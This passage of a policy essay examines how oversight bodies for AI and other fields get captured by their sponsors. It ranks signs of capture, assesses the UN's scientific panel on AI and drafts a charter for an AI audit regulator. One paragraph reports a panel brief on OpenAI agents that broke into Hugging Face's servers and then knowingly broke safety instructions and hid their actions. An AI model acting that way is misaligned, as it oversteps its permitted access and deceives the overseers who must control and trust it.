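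Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, out of the $80 million the group had raised by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). On the other side, the Leading the Future network has received more than $140 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Neither sum is legitimacy laundering in itself, because these are known interests spending money on elections. But Public First Action has ties to political committees with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, and a voter who saw their advertisements would not guess that an AI company had helped fund the nonprofit.

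Philanthropists who support regulation usually have less to gain commercially, but they also choose which concerns get studied. Birhane and colleagues disclose that their laboratory receives money from the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, among others. Readers can weigh that funding against the paper's conclusions and use its description of its methods to check the counting.

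### Open advocacy or a front group

Funding records alone cannot settle the matter. The tobacco companies announced their council in the newspapers, and OpenAI's sponsorship was in a state filing, but a children's charity deciding how to answer an email is unlikely to search state records first. It is more useful to know what people saw when a group asked for their support. Reporters can collect the emails, and saved copies of the group's website show whether it named the sponsor that day.

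Control is harder to establish. An investigator would want to know who drafted the group's positions, who hired its staff and whether members could change the text. If the child-safety coalition's members could have added a stronger right to sue over OpenAI's objections, it was a real coalition in which OpenAI was one wealthy member. Internal documents could show this, but in the tobacco case it took decades of lawsuits to get them.

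Outsiders can also watch for positions that go against the sponsor's interests, the same sign that separates independent NGOs from GONGOs. Public First Action favors transparency rules and limits on exports of AI chips, both of which Anthropic wants, so their agreement is little evidence either way about the group's independence. Opposing a bill that Anthropic backed, such as the draft Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, would be stronger evidence of independence. Outsiders can also look at what members do once they learn who pays, since groups that stay in the child-safety coalition knowing about OpenAI's role have chosen to ally with OpenAI.

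The independence of funded research depends partly on who chooses the questions. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. It promises in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* that research teams will control their conclusions and that even negative results will be published. Many of the tobacco council's grantees could also publish what they found, and the industry gained mostly from the choice of questions. The charter that OpenAI signed already includes a research program. The network would look more independent if its teams could add questions that OpenAI might not welcome, such as whether long conversations with ChatGPT make suicidal teenagers worse.

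## Warning signs that a body has been captured

Lawsuits eventually opened the tobacco companies' files, but by then their research council had run for four decades. Outsiders usually have to judge an oversight body while it is still operating, from what they can see.

The cases suggest nine signs of capture. The clearest is that the body has never acted against its sponsor, meaning that it has never made a decision or published a finding that the sponsor did not want. The other eight are useful mainly if they help to predict this one, so the table lists five bodies that have acted against their sponsors, followed by five that seldom or never have. For auditors and evaluators, the sponsor is the company under review. A question mark means that the public evidence is inconclusive.

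| Body | Sponsor picks its people | Staff answer to sponsor | One funder | Cannot investigate | Sponsor may cut findings | Activity in place of results | Praise abroad, silence at home | Crowds out critics | Defied sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru's ombudsman, 1996–2000 | partly | ? | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Axon's first ethics board | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
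| Meta's Oversight Board | partly | no | partly | partly | no | partly | no | no | yes |
| METR | yes | no | no | partly | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | no | partly | partly | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| India's human rights commission | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | yes | partly | no | rarely |
| China Society for Human Rights Studies | yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | yes | yes | no |
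| Riyadh's AI ethics center | yes | partly | partly | yes | ? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gujarat's auditors, old terms | yes | no | yes | no | ? | no | no | no | rarely |
| Tobacco research council | yes | partly | yes | no | ? | yes | no | no | no |

Some of these ratings are debatable. OpenAI's board gets a "partly" for staff because half its members were company executives. The tobacco council gets one because industry lawyers chose some of its projects, and the Riyadh center gets one because its chair still runs the Saudi data authority.

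Several bodies do not fit the comparison. Google's council never met. The British and American AI institutes have criticized companies, but their sponsors are governments. Anthropic's trust has had no public conflict with the company. Too little is known about who controls the child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded. Peru's ombudsman has had a mixed record since 2023.

### Ranking the signs

A sign is more informative if it appears mostly among the bodies that did not defy their sponsors. One way to measure this is to calculate how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. For example, three of the ten bodies show praise abroad with silence at home, at least partly, and all three are in the lower half of the table. Of the 120 ways to pick three bodies out of ten, 10 fall entirely in the lower half, so chance would produce this split one time in 12. The next table ranks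 the signs by this probability, counting "partly" as yes and leaving out question marks.

| Sign | Bodies that defied sponsor | Bodies that did not | Odds by chance | When it shows | Can outsiders see it? | Honest bodies that also show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise abroad, silence at home | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 in 12 | After a year or two of statements | Yes, by comparing the two | Agencies that openly represent their country |
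| Activity in place of results | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 in 6 | In the first annual report | Yes | Young bodies with no results yet |
| Staff answer to sponsor | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 in 4 | On opening | Often, in the statute or staff list | Bodies that borrow experts while they recruit |
| Crowds out critics | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 in 2 | When the sponsor faces scrutiny | Yes, on speaking lists | Groups with many sincere supporters |
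| Sponsor picks its people | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 in 2 | Before opening | Yes | Most courts |
| One funder | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 in 9 | Before opening | Usually | Most public watchdogs |
| Cannot investigate | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | Points the wrong way | Before opening | Yes, in the charter | Advisory boards, scientific panels |
| Sponsor may cut findings | 1 of 5 | Unknown | None | When the parties agree terms | Only if someone publishes the terms | Evaluators who handle secrets |
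| Never defies sponsor | Used to sort | Used to sort | None | After the first real conflict | Yes, if decisions are public | New bodies, or ones whose sponsors behave well |

The signs near the top mostly concern what a body does, while those near the bottom concern how its founders set it up. This order fits the research showing that formal independence is a poor guide to actual independence. Unfortunately, the weaker signs are available earlier, because anyone can read a charter on the first day, but it takes years to learn whether a commission will criticize its government.

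Praise abroad combined with silence at home is a weaker warning sign than its first-place odds suggest. A company board rarely has a "home" and an "abroad", so the sign is mainly useful for the four government-sponsored bodies. It sorts those four correctly, since only Peru's early ombudsman lacks it. But silence at home is nearly the same thing as never defying the sponsor, so the two were bound to occur together.

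Surprisingly, a lack of investigative power is a poor warning sign of capture. India's commission, Gujarat's auditors and the tobacco council's scientists could all gather evidence and were captured anyway. Meta's Board and METR had to ask for evidence but still published criticism. Investigative power is still worth having, since it clearly helped Peru's ombudsman.

These ten cases are not a random sample, because bodies become well known by defying a powerful sponsor or failing scandalously, and the many that do neither leave little record. Raters also know how the famous cases ended, which probably pulls doubtful ratings toward the expected answer. Changing one rating can reorder the list. If India's "partly" for praise abroad became a "no", the odds for that sign would rise from 1 in 12 to 2 in 9, and activity counts would take first place.

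### False alarms and missed cases

Appointment and funding show where a sponsor has leverage over a body, but not whether the sponsor has used it. If either were proof of capture, almost every court and ombudsman would count as captured. The accreditation committee for human rights institutions also shows the appointment warning sign, because the institutions it grades supply its members, yet it recommended downgrading India.

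Government influence over a text also varies in strength. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes an advisory panel of government nominees who comment on drafts. Commenting is much weaker than cutting text, as long as the authors can ignore the comments. A right to cut text is common where evaluators handle secrets, so a more revealing sign is whether the body may tell readers about a cut. METR could do so in November 2026, whereas the public learned from a newspaper that officials had paused the American center's reports.

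Reporting activity counts is also not a warning sign by itself, because every ombudsman counts complaints. It becomes one when a body drops a figure that embarrasses its sponsor, as India's commission did with deaths in custody. Insiders on a board can also vote against the company's leadership. OpenAI's three outside directors were one vote short of the majority they needed to dismiss Sam Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, supplied it.

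A body's decisions against its sponsor can give a false impression of independence if they do the sponsor no harm. Getting Meta to make one policy change it didn't want would therefore be stronger evidence of the Oversight Board's independence than the board's many rulings on individual posts.

The list also misses some cases of capture. Gujarat's auditors showed only two of the signs, being chosen and paid by the factories. Both signs rank low, yet the auditors were falsifying readings on a large scale. A body with none of the more telling signs may therefore still be captured.

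### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The list was built from ten cases, so it will fit those ten. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a fairer test. The 40-member panel reviews existing research on AI for governments, and it published a preliminary report in July 2026 and its first short brief in September. The UN's member states and its donors sponsor the panel, which assesses AI companies and, in part, those same states.

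The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, directed the secretary-general to hold an open call and propose 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel's *FAQ* says that more than 2,600 people applied. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

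No single government picked the Panel, and the country with the strongest AI companies opposed it. Governments still had some influence, because the resolution asked for "due consideration" of their nominations. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated. An American diplomat complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. The Panel therefore partly shows the first warning sign, a sponsor that picks the body's people.

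Some members work for companies the Panel assesses. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology firms in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Panel's *Panel Members* page lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, and a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that also develops AI. That makes five out of 40, a much smaller share than companies had on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

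The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) praises Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and lists Meta's Llama and Sberbank's GigaChat among examples of open AI models. AlphaFold and Llama would appear in almost any such survey, but readers cannot tell whether the companies' employees worked on those passages. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that members must disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, but that the Panel's report does not include their declarations. The Panel's rating for staff is also "partly".

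The resolution gave the Panel no budget. It asked the secretary-general to provide staff "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which were to be public. The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund. Having four donors should keep any one of them from controlling the Panel, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions, and that if one donor gave nearly all the money, the Panel would in practice have a single funder. They also say that this is "not evidence of capture", so the fairest rating is a question mark.

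*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are a good reason to publish the declarations of interest and the amounts donated. They are weaker evidence that the money changed any finding, because the Panel had published a brief critical of OpenAI four days earlier.

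The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from several other UN agencies. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says governments did not want to leave this job to that office, partly because UN agencies compete for work on AI. The UN's university employs the three editing and drafting assistants, but they answer to the Panel on content.

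The Panel's findings need no UN approval, and nobody outside the Panel has a formal right to cut them. By contrast, governments approve the main summary of the UN's climate panel line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could revise an AI report by a two-thirds vote, but the Assembly did not adopt the idea. Oweke writes that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel, and richer countries refused.

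The resolution sets two limits on what the Panel can say, though it does not forbid the Panel to name a state or a company. The Panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it can report that a company neglected a safeguard but cannot advise a government to fine the company. The Panel must also leave out military AI, probably the subject on which states would least welcome outside scrutiny. But states imposed this limit openly, as British ministers did when they narrowed their AI institute's work.

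In practice the Panel has named a company, in its September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that the people responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. OpenAI had itself disclosed the incident, so naming the company was not very bold. Criticizing the training methods was bolder, because the criticism may also apply to companies that employ members of the Panel. But Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

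The July report is less direct about governments. Its section on human rights warns that AI surveillance gives governments and businesses more control over society but names no government. A passage on elections describes fake phone calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" and a platform accused of favoring a candidate, without naming the leader or the platform. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a related complaint, that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. An honest scientific body might also avoid names, since 40 experts from rival countries have to agree on the text, but the omissions still spare the Panel's sponsors from criticism.

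The Panel cannot investigate, because it reviews research that others have done, and Tucker and colleagues note that much of its evidence on AI capabilities comes from developers. That sign proved uninformative in the ten cases. The Panel shows neither of the two most informative signs, and its profile is closest to that of Axon's first ethics board, with staff the only clear difference. But Gujarat's auditors also lacked those signs, so their absence is only mildly reassuring. The Panel has also published too little to be judged on its record.

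The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Panel's members will write it knowing that governments in the Assembly may vote later that year on whether the Panel continues. If the report still criticizes a named government's use of AI, that will be better evidence of the Panel's independence than anything in the resolution.

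## Structural safeguards and the evidence for them

Peru's ombudsman stood up to Alberto Fujimori's government in the 1990s but has been a weaker check since 2023, under the same statute. Rules alone evidently cannot make a body independent, but they can make interference slower, more difficult or more visible, and some rules do this better than others.

According to the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), few researchers have tried to isolate the effect of any one feature of independence. The study's survey of 48 economic regulators in 26 countries is a good guide to what rules exist and where regulators feel pressure, but the regulators were describing themselves. The ratings below therefore rest partly on the cases in earlier sections.

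| Safeguard | Route to capture that it mainly blocks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared appointment, fixed terms, limits on removal | Takeover | Moderate: cases, and correlations across countries |
| Money the overseen do not control each year | Takeover | Weak to moderate: cases |
| Legal right to information | Weakness by design | Weak: cases that point both ways |
| Duty to hear complaints | Weakness by design, takeover | Moderate: correlations, and Peru compared with Chile |
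| Right to publish without consent | Takeover | Weak to moderate: cases |
| Random assignment of auditors | Takeover, some cultural capture | Strong, but from one experiment that changed four things |
| Outside accreditation | Takeover | Weak to moderate: a few reforms under threat of a lower grade |
| Required public answer to recommendations | Weakness by design | Weak: mostly one company's own counts |

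Most of these rules do little against cultural capture. Moss and Carpenter list other remedies, such as consulting a wider range of independent experts and appointing "devil's advocates" inside an agency to argue against the prevailing view.

### Appointment, terms and removal

Sharing appointment power forces a sponsor to win over people it does not control. Fujimori's party had to do this in 1996 because it lacked two thirds of the seats in Congress. But the candidate is often chosen before any vote. In the OECD survey, governments nominated the heads or board members of most regulators, and a few regulators said this usually happened "behind closed doors". Only eight regulators relied on a selection committee or an outside panel. A parliament that holds a public hearing on one candidate has little influence if a minister has already rejected the others in private.

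GANHRI's accreditation committee for human rights commissions looks at how candidates are found. In its *SCA recommendation for German Institute for Human Rights* (2022), GANHRI objected that several bodies each chose members by their own procedures and that parliament did not advertise its vacancies. So appointment by several parties is not enough if each follows a private process. In Greece, the commission sent nominating bodies a letter asking them to respect the Paris Principles. In its *SCA recommendation for Greece* (2017), GANHRI called for the process to be set out in law, regulations or binding guidelines instead.

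Protection from removal can fail if the government can abolish the office instead. An EU directive of 1995 required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in 2008 for a six-year term, and the law allowed his removal only on narrow grounds and by a two-thirds vote of parliament. He carried out high-profile investigations into the government's use of data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. Hungary abolished his office at the end of 2011, before his term ended, and opened a new authority the next day under a head whom the prime minister had proposed.

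Hungary argued that it was free to reorganize its institutions. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed, but held that a reorganization must let the person in office finish the term. Otherwise the threat of early removal could lead an authority into "prior compliance", meaning that it tries to please the government without being asked. The ruling came in April, when Jóri had less than six months of his term left.

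Two earlier rulings dealt with less overt influence. Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities* reports that Germany had placed the authorities that supervised private companies under state scrutiny, and defended this as the administration's internal monitoring. In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the directive. The Court's *Commission v Austria* concerned an authority with staff and organizational links to the Federal Chancellery. Peers (2014) explains that Austria lost because its authority was formally part of the civil service, which could create an appearance of partiality. None of these judgments establishes how often such arrangements lead to biased decisions, but they show how a government can keep its influence without breaking the rules on dismissal.

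Fixed terms also protect independence less than they seem to. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, reports that new American presidents have historically gained a majority of their own party on independent commissions within 13 to 14 months of taking over from the other party. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20 months, which is still less than half a term. Many members leave early, and the average presidential appointee stays about two years. Barkow sees more promise in a rule that reserves seats for the opposing party, because a member who disagrees can publish a dissent that alerts Congress and the press.

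Restrictions on the jobs that regulators can take after leaving office are meant to stop the revolving door between regulators and industry. Twenty-four of the regulators the OECD surveyed had such restrictions for board members, usually for one or two years, but only two paid people during the wait. As a result, some boards have filled up with people near retirement and civil servants who can return to their ministries. Civil servants who expect to go back may be reluctant to annoy the government, so an unpaid waiting period can reduce capture by industry while making capture by the state more likely.

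### Money

A regulator's independence seems to depend less on where its money comes from than on who sets the amount and how often. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, faced a threatened budget cut when the commission tried to write rules on auditor independence. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could send its budget request to Congress and the president's budget office at the same time, but the administration still changed the request, and the commission went three decades without a significant increase after inflation.

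Funding a regulator through industry fees avoids the yearly budget vote but creates other problems. Two American banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, which could easily switch to another regulator. Barkow describes how the two agencies competed for these institutions by overriding state consumer protection laws. In Latvia, ministers set the levy that funds the utilities regulator, while ministries control some of the companies it regulates. During the global financial crisis, the ministers cut the levy from 0.2% to 0.17%, a 15% reduction. This may have been ordinary austerity, but the regulator had no protection against a cut made for other reasons.

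A budget that runs for several years gives politicians fewer chances to punish a decision. The OECD survey identified only two regulators with such budgets, Britain's energy regulator Ofgem and its French counterpart. Both still face pressure when their budgets come up for renewal, which is also the main weakness of the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board.

### Information and complaints

A legal right to information helps because, as Barkow points out, the regulated industry often holds the only good data on itself. But the right does not ensure that anyone investigates. India's human rights commission, for example, can gather evidence, yet it assigns police officers to examine the police. Similarly, the American securities regulator acted on certain widespread and well-known abuses in the trading of investment funds only after New York's attorney general had brought a case under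 state law. A second body with overlapping powers may therefore help as much as giving the first one stronger powers. Companies can also evade the right by answering slowly or narrowly, unless employees are free to volunteer information.

A duty to hear complaints gives ordinary people a reason to defend the body. Linos and Pegram found complaint handling particularly useful among the safeguards they studied, and the comparison of Peru with Chile suggests the same. But an office can fulfill the duty on paper by accepting complaints and closing them without doing much. Powerful groups can also use the process for their own purposes. The OECD warns that strong lobbies can hijack public consultations to delay decisions, and a large AI company could similarly file complaints about its rivals.

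### Publication and public answers

An overseer that can publish without consent can appeal to the public when it loses an argument in private. Some regulators in the OECD study did so when companies tried to influence them through ministers, though according to the report this works badly where the media are not diverse. METR could at least tell readers about Anthropic's cuts in November 2026, whereas officials could pause the American AI center's reports. No experiment has tested this safeguard, and censored reports are hard to count because the public rarely sees the originals.

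A sponsor can also allow publication and ignore the result. A duty to answer each recommendation, like Meta's promise to reply to its Oversight Board within 60 days, prevents silence but still lets the sponsor refuse. The sponsor can also call a recommendation implemented after carrying out only part of it. The remedy is to let the body that made the recommendation decide when the work is complete.

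### Random assignment and accreditation

Random assignment of auditors has the best evidence of the eight safeguards. That evidence comes from the Gujarat experiment, which also made three other changes, and random assignment may achieve less without them. It prevents clients from rewarding lenient auditors with more audits, but a company could still reward them by buying other services from the same firm.

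Accreditation adds a second body to oversee the first. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) can act quickly. In early 2023 it opened special reviews of Russia's and Myanmar's institutions, and later that year it recommended that Russia's lose its status (GANHRI, 2023). India's institution has kept its A grade, although concerns were first raised in 2011. An invasion and a military coup are presumably easier to judge than a dispute over a list of police investigators. A government can also gain years by repeatedly promising reforms, so deadlines matter as much as standards.

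AI bodies would find one of GANHRI's older standards hard to meet. The *General Observations* of the ICC (as GANHRI was then called) Sub-Committee on Accreditation say that an institution needs a basis in the constitution or in law, because an order from the executive cannot ensure "permanency and independence". America's AI center was set up under an executive order and still has no statute of its own.

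### A charter for an AI audit regulator

Suppose a parliament wants a regulator to audit the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A charter based on the evidence so far might read:

1. An act of parliament creates the regulator. Any law that merges, renames or replaces it must let the members finish their terms in the new body.
2. Five members serve single ten-year terms, and one term ends every two years, never in an election year. An independent panel must advertise each vacancy, publish its criteria and shortlist three people. Parliament elects one of them by a two-thirds vote. If it has not done so within 90 days, the panel's first choice takes office.
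3. Only a court can remove a member, and only for misconduct or incapacity.
4. Members must not work for a developer or an auditor for two years after leaving. They receive half pay during that time.
5. Every developer must pay a levy, at a rate that parliament sets for five years at a time. No developer can choose a different regulator.
6. Developers must give the regulator any documents, systems and staff it asks for, without advance notice. They must not punish an employee for answering its questions.
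7. The regulator must hear complaints from anyone and tell each person within 60 days what it has done.
8. The regulator must draw each developer's auditor by lot, pay a fixed fee from the levy and have a second auditor recheck a fifth of the work. Auditors must not sell developers anything else.
9. The regulator must publish every audit without needing anyone's consent. It may cut dangerous details and trade secrets, but it must mark each cut, say whether the verdict depends on it and show a parliamentary committee the full text.
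10. Developers and ministers must answer each recommendation in public within 60 days. Only the regulator can declare a recommendation complete.
11. Foreign regulators and academics must review the regulator every five years. It can postpone a review once, by no more than a year.
12. The regulator may fine a developer or suspend a model.

Most clauses use "must" because Linos and Pegram's study of the Paris Principles found that authoritarian governments largely ignored whatever the drafters had left flexible. Clause 12 uses "may" because a duty to suspend a model for every fault would make the regulator reluctant to find any. The regulator still needs penalties for honest audits to matter, and Gujarat's pollution board had them.

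Under clause 2, the number of seats that change hands during one government matters more than the length of each term. With seven members on seven-year terms, four seats, a majority, would change hands during a four-year government, compared with two seats if there were five members on ten-year terms. Early resignations could speed this up, though half pay afterward removes one reason to leave for industry while an offer is available. Keeping vacancies out of election years follows advice in The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016), which warns that pressure on a regulator grows when events such as an election, a jump in oil prices and a change of leader coincide.

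The 90-day limit is meant to prevent long vacancies like those in Peru, Argentina and India. However, one third of parliament could block every candidate and wait for the panel's favorite. The panel would then in effect make the appointment, so the same concern about independence would apply to whoever appoints the panel. Spreading the panel's seats among courts, universities and consumer groups would help, but no design removes the problem entirely.

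Assigning auditors by lot, as clause 8 requires, would keep most of its value even while only a few organizations can examine advanced models. If two are qualified, a company can guess its auditor half the time, but it still cannot reward a lenient one with next year's contract. The lot would fail only if one organization were left, and Parliament might then do better to hire testers directly, as Britain does. If Parliament had to shorten the charter, it could start by cutting the last duty in clause 10 and the reviews in clause 11, which have the weakest evidence behind them.

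Ordinary law cannot fully enforce clause 1, because a later parliament can repeal that law. Jóri's case reached a court only because EU law took precedence over Hungary's constitution. A country outside such a system would need to put the clause in its constitution or in a treaty.

### What the EU requires for AI

The EU's AI Act sets much looser rules for national authorities than this charter does. *Article 70* requires each country to choose at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems, and one notifying authority, which handles the bodies that certify them. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and have "adequate" money, staff and equipment. The article does not specify who appoints their leaders, how long they serve or when a government can dismiss them.

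A government might argue that this demands less than the "complete independence" it owes its data protection authority, especially since the EU court described that phrase as clear in itself. The argument could fail, because the reasoning about prior compliance applies equally well to an AI regulator. The question will stay open until a case arises, and as Jóri found, a ruling can take most of a term.

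The article requires governments to report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough resources. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations. If the reports were public, an underfunded authority could cite its own government's figures.

### Objections to formal safeguards

Formal guarantees of independence can disguise a lack of it. Under the law that replaced Jóri's office, the new authority was to act "in full independence from other bodies". Hungary told the EU court that it could not obey a ruling against it, because removing the new head would violate that person's independence. Carefully written rules may therefore make a sham more convincing to foreigners. Conversely, The Regulatory Review notes that a regulator inside a ministry may be more independent than one outside it.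 Rules are still worth having, because without Jóri's written six-year term the Commission could not have shown that Hungary had broken a promise. Outsiders can check compliance with a firm rule more easily than with a promise to "respect independence", which can be reconciled with almost any conduct.

The camouflage objection is strongest where no court or newspaper can expose a breach. In those settings, a charter like the one above would mostly help donors and accreditors who are willing to act on it.

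Another objection is that insulation weakens democratic control. As Barkow puts it, "one person's political pressure is another person's democratic accountability." Under clause 2, voters might wait up to ten years to get rid of a bad member. Germany defended state scrutiny on the same grounds, which are respectable.

Democracies still give many regulators a good deal of insulation from politics. The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022) reports that 87% of energy regulators in OECD countries are independent in status, but only about half of air transport regulators are. A later OECD review found that a single government body still appointed the leaders of most regulators in its sample, so legally independent regulators often have one appointing authority. The usual compromise is that elected politicians set the goals but do not decide individual cases.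 Under the charter, parliament would define which models count as advanced, set the levy and change the safety standards by law. A minister could publish a letter saying what the government expects, as some governments already do, but could not order the regulator to clear a particular model.

Giving elected politicians a say over each decision also gives industry another way to influence it. The White House has long reviewed proposed rules from many American agencies, and congressional auditors found that these reviews led to significant changes in eight of twelve rules they studied. Barkow argues that when pressure comes mainly from one side, such reviews tend to make capture worse, since companies can lobby the president's staff as well as the agency. The reviews also help coordinate policy, so the case against them is weaker for agencies that face strong lobbies on both sides.

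Politicians who benefit from a captured regulator will not vote to fix it. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, made this point in reply to Barkow and suggested a body inside the executive branch to investigate and document capture. His bolder version would require the executive to adopt the body's recommendations unless Congress formally objected, which reverses the usual default, much as clause 2 does for vacancies. The proposal would help against capture by industry but would do little against capture by the state, because the investigators would work for the government under suspicion.

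Small states may struggle to find enough independent experts. The AI Act expects each national authority to have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, personal data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety. A country with a million people may have only a handful of such experts, many of whom studied together or have worked for the same companies. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could disqualify nearly all of them.

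Small neighboring states could share a list of auditors, who are scarce. This would also make it less likely that an auditor knew the client. Each country could keep its own complaints desk and power to suspend a model, since neither needs many specialists. Article 70 lets a government give the work to an existing authority. Its data protection office might be a good choice because it already has the stronger protection that the EU court has enforced. The risk is that two unpopular tasks would then share one small budget.

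### Joining, resigning or refusing

Most bodies have no such charter, and they recruit by inviting well-known people. An invited expert has to decide whether to join before knowing if the body will turn out like Peru's ombudsman or like Google's council.

Experts have more reason to join a body that might be a sham if they can resign publicly. Suppose that joining an honest body would do 10 units of good, lending one's name to a sham would do 6 units of harm, and a prompt public resignation would undo 4 of those 6. An expert who is free to resign publicly should accept if the chance that the body is honest exceeds about 17%. For an expert who has signed a promise of silence, the threshold is about 38%. The numbers are invented, but losing the option of public resignation generally raises the threshold, so a gag clause is a good reason to refuse. The calculation assumes that the expert would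 recognize a sham and really leave, which becomes harder after a year of friendly meetings.

Experts invited to join a body can get conditions most easily before the sponsor announces its members. They could reasonably ask for the mandate and members' pay to be public, for the right to publish a dissent, and for the right to disclose what the body asked to see and did not get. Famous candidates can demand more because they give the sponsor more credibility. If the sponsor says no, an expert can decline to join and publish the rejected conditions. Declining silently leaves the seat open for someone less demanding, and the public learns nothing.

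Resigning is more effective when several members do it together, because a single departure is easier to describe as a personal matter. Nine members of Axon's board left within days of one another. Staying can also be defensible. Thomas Metzinger remained in the European Commission's expert group until it finished its guidelines, and outsiders know about the deleted "red lines" largely because he then spoke about them.

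In countries that imprison critics, a citizen on an official AI council cannot safely do any of this in public, so their silence doesn't imply approval. Foreign members can usually speak once they are home, and their names impress other governments most, so they have less excuse for accepting vague terms.

An expert who joins such a body can write down on the first day which events would justify leaving, such as a hidden report or a decision the body had a right to review but never saw. Giving a copy to an outside colleague makes such an event harder to explain away later.
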